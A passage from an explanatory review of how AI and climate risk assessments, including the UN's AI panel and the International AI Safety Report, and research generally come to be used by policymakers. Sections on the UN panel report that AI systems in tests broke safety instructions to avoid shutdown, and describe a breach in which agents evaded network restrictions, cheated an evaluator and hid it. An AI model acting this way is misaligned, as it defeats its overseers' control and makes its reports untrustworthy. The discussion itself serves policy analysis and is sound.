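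The project's explanation was that each audience has to find an assessment credible, salient and legitimate, and that this depends more on years of contact between scientists and users than on the final document. The evidence comes from case studies that the researchers picked for comparison, so "most" is a judgement, not a measured rate. But the project examined failures as well as successes, which few studies of influential reports do.

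### Erring on the side of least drama

Assessments that require agreement among hundreds of people can understate change. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, compared past predictions with later observations and argued that climate scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientists' professional values. Scientists prize restraint and objectivity, and they lose more standing for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger.

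Their account of sea level shows how this works. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Glaciologists knew that ice sheets might slide into the sea faster as the world warmed, but they could not agree on how to model this, so the IPCC left any such acceleration out of the range and said so in the text. Many readers saw only the numbers. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate for the ice sheets, and the top of the range rose to 98 centimetres. The 2007 range had counted the most alarming part of the forecast as zero because experts disagreed about it.

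Brysse and colleagues chose their examples, and other predictions have been more accurate. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about future emissions. So scientists do not always understate what will happen. The bias is most likely where the evidence is thin and the possible outcome is extreme, as is the case in most AI risk analyses.

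Political pressure could produce the same result. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise between governments. Keeping governments out of the drafting of AI assessments would remove political pressure, but it would not change the habits of the scientists on the panel.

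#### "Very likely" and the glacier error

The IPCC tries to be exact about uncertainty by giving ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how much evidence there is and how well experts agree about it.

Readers interpret the IPCC's probability phrases as less extreme than the IPCC defines them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, and asked what probability each phrase conveyed. People took "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10 percent. Their estimates were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentences also included the numbers. An author who writes that a catastrophe is "very unlikely"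 may therefore alarm readers more than intended, and one who writes that it is "very likely" may alarm them less than intended.

The IPCC's most famous mistake was to exaggerate how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear. Its 2007 report stated that this was very likely to happen by 2035. The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article, and glaciologists thought it physically impossible. After the error became news in early 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

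The council found that the process had been successful overall, but that the IPCC had been slow to respond to the glacier error. It also found that reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication and the authors had failed to follow up. In other places, it found, authors had expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence. The IPCC then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting mistakes. One wrong sentence in a report of nearly a thousand pages had brought it months of bad publicity, far more harm than it had suffered for leaving out the ice sheets. An author who had experienced both would probably have become more cautious about dramatic claims.

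### Two panels for AI

The British government commissioned the first international assessment of AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who is one of the best-known people warning about AI. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Panel members could comment and dissent, but Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain had set the rules alone and given the chair full editorial control. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent, calling the report's tone "excessively negative".

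The first full edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A year was too long to wait between editions, so Bengio's team published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and the other on safeguards.

The UN's panel is newer and has a broader membership. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. The United States could easily have objected. That same morning, it called a vote on another resolution, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

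The agreement did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links with a state-owned bank. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia had voted the same way as Russia and China.

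The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the Secretary-General to recommend members after an open call, with no more than two from any country or employer. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

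The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. They published a brief on loss of control on 21 September. The table compares the IPCC with the two AI bodies.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Governments elect the bureau, which selects authors from nominees | The British government chose the chair; countries nominated advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
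| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The panel itself, by broad consensus |
| Pace | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates between editions | A year, with briefs between reports |
| Scope | Causes, effects and possible responses | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Speculative risks | Scenarios and a fixed scale of likelihood | Describes the range of expert opinion | Describes mechanisms and evidence; gives no probability of catastrophe |

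Countries argued at length over how much influence governments should have over the UN panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say over its members, while rich countries opposed any such role for governments. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he has first-hand knowledge but represented one side. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Oweke also notes that the panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

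The two AI bodies overlap. Bengio leads both, and the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeatedly cites the second International AI Safety Report, including for the claims that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill and that existing governance measures are insufficient. An official who finds the same warning in both documents therefore does not have two independent confirmations of it.

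### What happens to a speculative claim

The UN panel can only synthesize existing research, and it must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". These two rules account for most of what the panel leaves out. The next table compares six claims that are common in AI risk analyses, most of them from *AI 2027*, with the wording in the panel's preliminary report and September brief. It shows what kind of claim the panel includes, but it is not evidence that the panel took any of them from *AI 2027*.

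| Claim in AI risk analyses | The UN panel's version | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do long, complex projects alone | One study found the length of tasks doubling every four to seven months | The year in which AI overtakes people |
| AI will speed up AI research | Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of new code, and "some forecasters expect" a feedback loop | How fast the loop runs and where it ends |
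| AI systems will deceive the people testing them | Laboratory tests have shown systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and oversight can't reliably catch scheming | The claim that advanced systems will do this by default |
| Rivals will cut corners on safety | International action could avoid a "race to the bottom" | Names of countries, and any military contest |
| AI could kill or sideline humanity | Some experts find this plausible and others highly unlikely | A probability |
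| Governments should license or slow development | A review of methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity | The recommendation |

The panel includes claims almost unchanged if a published measurement supports them. It includes claims about the future if it can attribute them to somebody, so "AI will" becomes "some forecasters expect". It leaves out dates and probabilities of disaster, as well as instructions to governments. The executive summary of the preliminary report warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction or an AI takeover.

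An assessment can also cite speculative work in support of a much milder claim. The panel cites *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) for the statement that methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute the panel's statement, and a reader would not guess from it what the institute thinks will follow.

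Arguments that cross several subjects fare worst in panel reports. *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on the claim that when people lose influence in one area of life, their defences in the others weaken. The preliminary report contains many parts of this argument. The economics chapter includes a scenario in which labour's share of income falls from about 60 percent towards zero, other passages cover dependence on chatbots and the erosion of a shared reality, and the executive summary mentions "authoritarian capture". But the panel organized its findings into seven domains, and the links between domains are the part of the argument with the least evidence. The report lists how individual use of AI affects whole societies among the questions that researchers understand poorly.

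The resolution's military exclusion removes more from the panel's scope, including hostile states' use of AI and an arms race between the United States and China. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was partly about the first, and much of the plot of *AI 2027* concerns the second.

#### From the laboratory to an incident

What counts as speculative can change quickly. In July the panel gave AI systems resisting control a few paragraphs in a long report, with evidence mainly from laboratory tests. In September, less than three months later, it published a separate brief on the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents had got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability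 to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in "a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This definition is much broader than the takeover in *AI 2027* and easier to study, because investigators can check whether people have lost control, even briefly and on a small scale. A sceptic could object that it also lets the panel use an alarming phrase for what may have been bad computer security. The panel partly agrees. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but considers the agents' goals the more serious concern.

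On its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel explains that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In the press release, it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel seems to have learned from the sea-level range, where a missing number looked like a small one. Busy readers may not notice the warning, though. The panel also gives "may" and "could" no fixed meanings, so readers will have to interpret them for themselves.

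### Critics of the UN panel

The best-developed criticism is that the panel pays too much attention to machines and too little to the companies that build them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces this to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The UN panel's definition leaves out objectives altogether and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI look like something nobody designed, and that warnings of catastrophe serve as free advertising for the industry.

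Lawmakers do borrow definitions, and the one in the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's, so the wording could matter. But Salvaggio also quotes the panel calling design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm", which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it has erased the designers.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, apply the same criticism to the brief. They argue that OpenAI's system did what its makers had built it to do, given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules against cheating. They see this as a corporate failure, for which courts already have remedies. They also object to the panel's language, such as its statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the good of the group, although the panel had included a disclaimer that such words do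 not imply humanlike minds.

Their most practical point is that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments grounds to act, so the panel did not need "a scientifically contested catastrophic-risk narrative". This is right about damage that has already happened, but it works less well for a catastrophe too big for any company to pay for, a difficulty the panel raises in its own discussion of liability. The two diagnoses are also compatible, since a company can be negligent in training a system that pursues the wrong goals.

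### Who has used the reports

The International AI Safety Report has the clearest link to a law. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on the international report and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, refers to the group's work in its opening findings. This is probably indirect conceptual use, since the international report helped the advisers describe the problem but contained no recommendations for the legislature to copy.

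The report may also have influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but this would be difficult to prove. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, so his ideas could have reached it without the report.

Other uses are looser. UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception*, written for the UN's leadership, lists the 2025 edition as a further resource. In February 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the second edition on a panel with Bengio, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The panel puts the report at the "discussed" stage of uptake, among people with the power to act on it.

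It is too early to expect a law based on the UN panel's documents. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the preliminary report at its launch, where he told governments "do not wait" and said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). He had called for international rules on AI for years, so Weiss would have classed this as political use. Two days after the brief's release, Bengio attended a meeting on AI at the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body. In October, the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon, an official body, published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), a long article on the brief. This is a small example, but Lebanon has no leading AI company or testing institute, and the panel's founders most wanted to reach countries like it.

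### How much evidence is enough?

Assessments report what research has established. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argues that such evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should in turn produce more of it. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Bommasani also helped write the California report.

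*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and screens out those that are new, diffuse or still to come, however serious they are. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can decide what to release. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades demanding that governments wait for more research before acting, and the paper warns that AI companies may do the same. It proposes 15 measures to bring evidence to light, including registration of advanced models, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

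The practical proposals overlap a good deal. Both groups would make companies disclose more, and either could support SB 53, which also covers incident reports and whistleblowers. They differ over what to do in the meantime. Governments have time to gather information and respond if the first clear evidence of a danger is likely to be a tolerable accident, but a rule that takes effect only afterwards is useless if that evidence is likely to be a catastrophe. Evidence about past AI systems can't show which is true of future ones, so the disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept.

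Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but the UN panel warns that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It calls this the "evidence dilemma", as does the International AI Safety Report. The panel's own report illustrates the problem. One of its main pieces of evidence that AI can do AI research is RE-Bench, a benchmark on which AI agents beat human experts at tasks of up to two hours. Researchers first published those results in November 2024. In July 2026 the panel sensibly warned readers to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", but it had no newer results of the same kind.

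The panel has told governments that waiting for clear evidence may be a mistake, but its mandate is to report the evidence without giving advice. An analysis like *Frontier AI Regulation* can recommend what to do about a danger that nobody has yet measured. The panel can confirm that the danger is worth taking seriously, which may be what a cautious official needs before reading such an analysis.

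### Is the IPCC a good model for AI?

The case for copying the IPCC rests on the involvement of governments. Hughes and colleagues argue that the people who must act on an assessment should help to make it, because they will then find it relevant and have trouble disowning it. Taking part also trains officials. Every member of the IPCC has a contact point in its government, and delegates who have argued over a summary for a week understand it better than if they had only read it. This training might be more valuable than the report itself for the many countries with few AI specialists of their own.

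Supporters also answer the complaint that the IPCC is slow by pointing to its special reports, which address questions governments have asked and take much less time than a full assessment cycle. The 1.5°C report took about two and a half years from the decision to produce it, and it was among the most influential the IPCC has written.

Even so, the first objection to an IPCC-style panel for AI is that it would be too slow. If an IPCC-style cycle had begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, its report would arrive in 2028 or 2029. Even a cycle of two and a half years would span several generations of AI models. Climate scientists can also rely on public measurements of a gradually changing physical system, whereas AI companies keep much of the relevant data private and much important AI research is never peer reviewed.

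Line-by-line approval could be worse for AI reports than it has been for climate reports. According to the UN panel, the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and their companies make almost all the leading models. Either government could block a sentence about its own companies. The United States has already voted against appointing the panel's members, and its delegates would be very unlikely to approve a paragraph on loss of control at OpenAI. The September brief came out quickly, about two months after the breach became public, mainly because nobody outside the panel had to approve it.

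In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN run a slow, broad process with government participation, to win political support, while a separate body of independent scientists reported every year on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a scientist-led UN report might dilute the discussion of risk and still fail to win governments over. The UN then set up a scientist-led panel anyway. The warning about dilution was partly right. The panel's preliminary report has a few paragraphs on loss of control among chapters on farming, education and jobs, but its first brief is entirely about loss of control.

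The world's two expert reports on AI have the same person at or near the top, and neither has a process for governments to endorse its findings. Governments could change this through the General Assembly, which may reconsider the panel's terms under the founding resolution. The review will take place in the session that begins in September 2027, a few months after the panel presents its first full annual report in New York.

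## Surveys and experiments on which research officials use

Kingdon, Guston and the scholars who compared environmental assessments mostly started with a decision or an institution and worked back to the reasons officials had listened. Other researchers have asked officials what they look for in a report. A few have run experiments in which they gave research to some officials, chosen at random, and not to others, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the research. Nearly all of this work concerns health, education, tax or foreign aid, but one experiment was about AI.

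### Truth tests and utility tests

In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas returned to the 155 mental health officials who had so rarely been able to name a specific use of research. The officials read short summaries of real studies, drawn from a set of 50. They rated each study on a list of features, such as whether its methods were sound and whether anyone could carry out its recommendations, and judged how useful it would be in their own work. Weiss and Bucuvalas then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the list to five "frames of reference":

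- Relevance: the topic falls within the official's responsibilities.
- Research quality: the methods are sound and the conclusions follow from the data.
- Conformity with expectations: the results fit what the official already knows or believes.
- Action orientation: the report shows what someone could feasibly do.
- Challenge to the status quo: the report questions current policy or the assumptions behind it.

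Officials gave higher usefulness ratings to reports that scored higher on any of the five. This is unsurprising for the first four, but officials also found reports that challenged current policy more useful, even though they had a motive to ignore research that found fault with their programmes.

Some of the frames could partly replace each other. Research quality mattered more when the results contradicted an official's expectations than when they matched them. Weiss and Bucuvalas called this the truth test. Officials can decide whether to believe a report by examining its methods or by comparing it with their experience, and they rely on one when the other doesn't help. Practical advice likewise mattered more when a report didn't challenge current policy than when it did. Weiss and Bucuvalas called this the utility test, because a report can be useful either by showing what to do next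 or by offering a different way to think about the problem.

A report that challenges current policy can therefore pass the utility test with thin recommendations. But it will usually also surprise its readers, and surprised readers scrutinize the methods. Methods are the weakest part of most AI risk analyses, because nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* challenges much of what governments assume about economic growth, so it might pass the utility test without a detailed plan. But an official who doesn't already find its story plausible has little to check it against.

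The truth test also suggests that the same analysis could become more persuasive after events that fit it. After the Hugging Face breach, a warning that AI systems might evade human control matched what officials had just seen, so they had less reason to worry about the methods behind it.

Officials are also more receptive at some times than others. Romsdahl (2005), in *When Do Environmental Decision Makers Use Social Science?*, reviewed the older literature and listed four situations in which the officials Weiss and Bucuvalas studied commonly looked for new information. They did so when they faced new circumstances, when a decision was important or expensive, when they lacked expertise and might have called in a consultant, and when they expected a challenge and wanted an authority to support them. Advanced AI puts most officials in all four situations at once, which should make them more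 receptive to research on it.

Politicians may be less likely than administrators to use research. Romsdahl also describes a 1987 study in which David Webber found that most legislators were unlikely to use policy research on their own. They used it more if they already respected social science, if the research supported their existing views, or if constituents asked about the subject. The openness to criticism that Weiss and Bucuvalas found in mental health agencies may not extend to legislatures.

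Weiss's project also included 100 social scientists. Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health*, compared the social scientists' judgements with those of the 155 officials. The social scientists expected officials to judge research by different standards, but the two groups judged it in much the same way. This is more evidence against Caplan's "two communities" theory.

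### Surveys in Canada and a review of barriers

Nabil Amara, Mathieu Ouimet and Réjean Landry (2004) surveyed 833 Canadian officials about their use of university research. The officials reported conceptual use more often than instrumental use, and both occurred alongside symbolic use in the same agencies. The survey covered factors such as how relevant officials found the research, how well researchers had adapted it for them, and how much contact the two groups had. A few factors predicted use, but differently for each kind. Advice on getting a report into a decision may therefore work poorly for changing how officials think.

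Two of the same researchers had earlier studied the people who produce research. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) reports a mail survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists in six disciplines. Its ladder has six rungs, much like the stages of uptake: researchers send their results to practitioners, who read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a decision and apply them. The main barrier was at the first rung, as many researchers never sent their results to anyone outside the university.

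This finding applies to the many technical papers on AI risk that no official ever receives. It is less relevant to *AI 2027*, which reached a vice president but stalled several stages later in the process of research use.

Romsdahl points out that in the same survey, Landry and his colleagues found that officials used research designed around their needs no more than research meant to advance scholarship. This contradicts the advice that writers on research use often give, which is to design projects around what officials need.

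In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues published a systematic review of 145 studies, most of them about health, on what helps and hinders research use. The factors reported most often were timely access to good, relevant research and contact between researchers and policymakers. This agrees with most of what theorists of boundary organizations say, but it is only a count of what people mention. If officials in 80 studies complained that research arrived late, that wouldn't show how much more of it they would have used if it had arrived on time. Oliver and colleagues also noted that few studies defined "evidence" or "policy" clearly, and that little was known about what officials had done with the research.

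### What officials cannot report about themselves

An official who likes a report may rate it highly on everything, including its methods, which could partly explain the link that Weiss and Bucuvalas found between quality and usefulness. The officials were also talking to social scientists about social science, so they may have been reluctant to admit ignoring it. And they were judging what they would do with a report, not what they had done. They found many reports useful but could rarely point to a specific use.

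Landry and his colleagues asked researchers whether practitioners had "read and understood" their reports, which few researchers could know. The survey therefore relied on perceptions, although Landry and his colleagues criticized older measures for doing so when behaviour could have been observed.

Researchers can learn a little more by making officials choose. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary at random, and their choices show how much they value each feature. Nakajima (2021) ran one with officials in American state and local education agencies. The officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own. They had no preference between experiments and observational research, even though an experiment is usually much better evidence that a policy caused a result.

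For *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and asked policymakers to choose between programmes to raise school enrolment. Policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the programme had a formal evaluation from the same country. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points.

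An AI risk analysis can't include a local trial of the risk it describes, but a scientist from the official's own country can vouch for it. If the result also holds for AI risk, a Kenyan or Brazilian member of the UN panel might do more to get the panel's reports used at home than another round of review would. But the choices were hypothetical, and real officials seldom compare two programmes that differ in only a few respects.

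### Brazilian mayors and taxpayer letters

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from an experiment in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with a confederation of municipalities that holds a convention for newly elected mayors every four years. In 2016 they randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter explained that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes on time, described trials that had measured the effect, and handed out a short policy brief. The other 937 mayors were not invited. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended.

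Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 32 percent said they used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. The average increase across everyone invited, whether or not they attended, was roughly four points.

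Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that mayors had simply learned that reminder letters existed, or that a bare recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence. They had also picked an easy case, since the letters were cheap, politically safe and likely to bring in money, and the invitation came from an organization that mayors trusted.

A separate experiment, with 764 municipal officials, tested whether research changed their beliefs about programmes for young children. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a study's results. On average they then moved their estimates towards its findings, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to large studies. Unlike Nakajima's education officials, they did not favour evidence from places more like their own, and gave no more weight to a study from Jamaica or Colombia than to one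 from the United States. No Brazilian study was available, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have valued local evidence.

### Which tested letters American cities kept

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied whether cities used the results of trials they had run themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, American cities tested new wording for letters, postcards and emails with help from the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. The messages urged residents to do things like pay overdue fines or apply for a tax deduction. The researchers later contacted the cities to find out which of the tested messages they had kept using.

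This follow-up covered 73 randomized trials in 30 cities. It was observational, because cities were not randomly assigned strong or weak results. Cities adopted the tested message after only 20 of the trials (27 percent), even though city staff had helped design the messages, lawyers had cleared them, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents.

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of messages with a positive, statistically significant effect and 25 percent of those that had done no good or had backfired. They adopted messages with larger effects somewhat more often, at 38 percent in the top third against 17 percent in the bottom third, but a gap of that size could be chance in so small a sample. Ignorance of the results probably does not explain why the evidence mattered so little, since 14 of the 15 staff members who recalled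 the results years later did so correctly.

It did matter whether the city had already been sending something similar. Cities kept the reworded version of an existing letter in 14 of 21 cases, but kept a communication newly created for the trial in only 6 of 52. The gap was 55 percentage points, whereas the researchers, government workers and others whom DellaVigna and colleagues had asked to predict the results expected a gap of 11 points on average.

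The gap was about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it remained after they adjusted for the policy area and the seniority of the staff involved. This counts against the possibility that departments that already sent letters were just better organized or keener on letters. The researchers attribute the gap to inertia. An existing letter goes out every month anyway, so someone only has to change the text, whereas a new letter needs a budget, a schedule and a person in charge. City employees who had let a successful message lapse, and others who had taken no part in the trials, said that support from their leaders would help most, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last.

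This kind of inertia probably affects AI policy too. California's SB 53 already obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, and the British institute already tests models. If an analysis proposes testing for one more dangerous capability, someone can adopt the proposal by editing an existing document. The slowdown proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* has no existing office, budget or standard document to build on. Likewise, in the Chatham House comparison of crises, governments responded best where institutions already existed.

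### How officials change their minds

Even an official who reads a study may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers at week-long workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey, mainly because interviewers could only interview them during breaks. Each participant estimated the effect of a development programme, saw new results that were randomly varied in size and precision, and then estimated the effect again.

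They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person should learn from evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate divided by the sum of the variances of the old estimate and the new result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 4 percentage points, and a study finds 8. If the two figures are equally uncertain, k is one half and the official should revise the estimate to 6. If the study's variance is three times that of the official's estimate, k is one quarter and the official should revise it to 5.

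Participants departed from Bayes' rule in two ways. They changed their beliefs more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse, and they took too little account of how precise the results were. A person with both biases could end up expecting an effect almost 10 percent larger than Bayes' rule implies, with a range of uncertainty 31 percent too narrow. Researchers showed much the same biases as policymakers, but policymakers started out more optimistic about the programmes and more certain, despite knowing less about them.

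On average, the Brazilian officials showed no such preference for good news, so the bias may depend on the setting or on how investigators measure it. If it extends to AI, it would be bad for risk analyses, which are nearly always worse news than their readers expect.

Neglect of precision could help an analysis at first and hurt it later. An official may hear a forecast that AI will probably overtake the best programmers in 2027, with a wide range around that date, simply as "2027". The official then takes the forecast more seriously than the evidence warrants, and feels misled if it hasn't happened by 2028. Leicht warned of this effect. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true value. A forecast about advanced AI has no sample size,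 so forecasters would need another way to make the uncertainty vivid.

### Introducing researchers to Congress

All these studies treated research as something an official reads or hears about. Max Crowley and colleagues (2021) instead tested introducing officials to researchers. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to get help from a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to carry on as usual, and did the same with 226 researchers who worked on children and families. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), written by one of the programme's developers, explains that staff ask an office what it is already working on, such as the opioid crisis, find researchers who study that subject, and then set up meetings and help both sides follow through.

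Legislators in the programme introduced 23 percent more bills that referred to research evidence than those in the control group, and their staff reported valuing research more. Behaviour in Congress is a much better measure than a questionnaire, but most bills never become law. A sponsor can also choose a policy first and then find a study to cite, so the experiment can't distinguish instrumental from symbolic use.

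The programme also starts from the issues an office already cares about. It could match an office that had AI on its list with an expert on loss of control, but not an office that had never thought about AI. This method can therefore strengthen a response to AI risk but is unlikely to start one.

### Stories and facts about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this subject. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to send emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They had registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

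There were six versions of the email, and each office got one at random. They differed in what they offered:

- Narrative: a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a man whom police had misidentified with facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- Expert information: neutral facts about AI, with fact sheets.
- Control: background on the think tank and a link to its website.

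Each of these came in two versions, one framing AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics and social effects. All six versions invited the legislator to a webinar that the Schiffs hosted in December 2021.

The Schiffs measured engagement by recording whether anyone clicked on a link to a story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. They didn't measure what legislators thought about AI afterwards, or whether those legislators introduced or voted for any bills.

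Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control email, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. The Schiffs concluded that stories were just as effective as facts, and the difference between the two figures is too small to show that stories were more effective. Both increases are relative to the control, so if 10 percent of offices had responded to the control email, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to 13.4 percent.

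The control email was also a weak comparison, because it was mostly about the organization that sent it. The experiment's clearest finding is that a legislator's office is more likely to respond to an email about AI than to one about a think tank.

The ethical frame did as well as the economic one, which was a surprise because American policymakers had mostly discussed AI as a source of innovation and national power. A later article for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), adds that the result held for legislators in both parties.

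Offices in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than offices in states where legislators meet for only about a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. The Schiffs see a dilemma for anyone who wants to inform policymakers cheaply, because the legislatures with the least information may need the emails most but have the fewest staff to read them.

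### Does a click lead anywhere?

Experiments by Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg, summarized in PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, help to interpret the Schiffs' result. They offered elected and aspiring politicians different kinds of information, and statistics and public opinion attracted the most interest. The differences were small. About 27 percent of the Danish local candidates they emailed clicked on an offer of statistics about climate change or schools, and about 23 percent clicked on an offer of research about media coverage. Still, the interest in public opinion is consistent with Webber's finding that legislators use research when constituents ask about its subject. A poll showing that voters worry about AI may do more than another forecast to get politicians to open a risk analysis.

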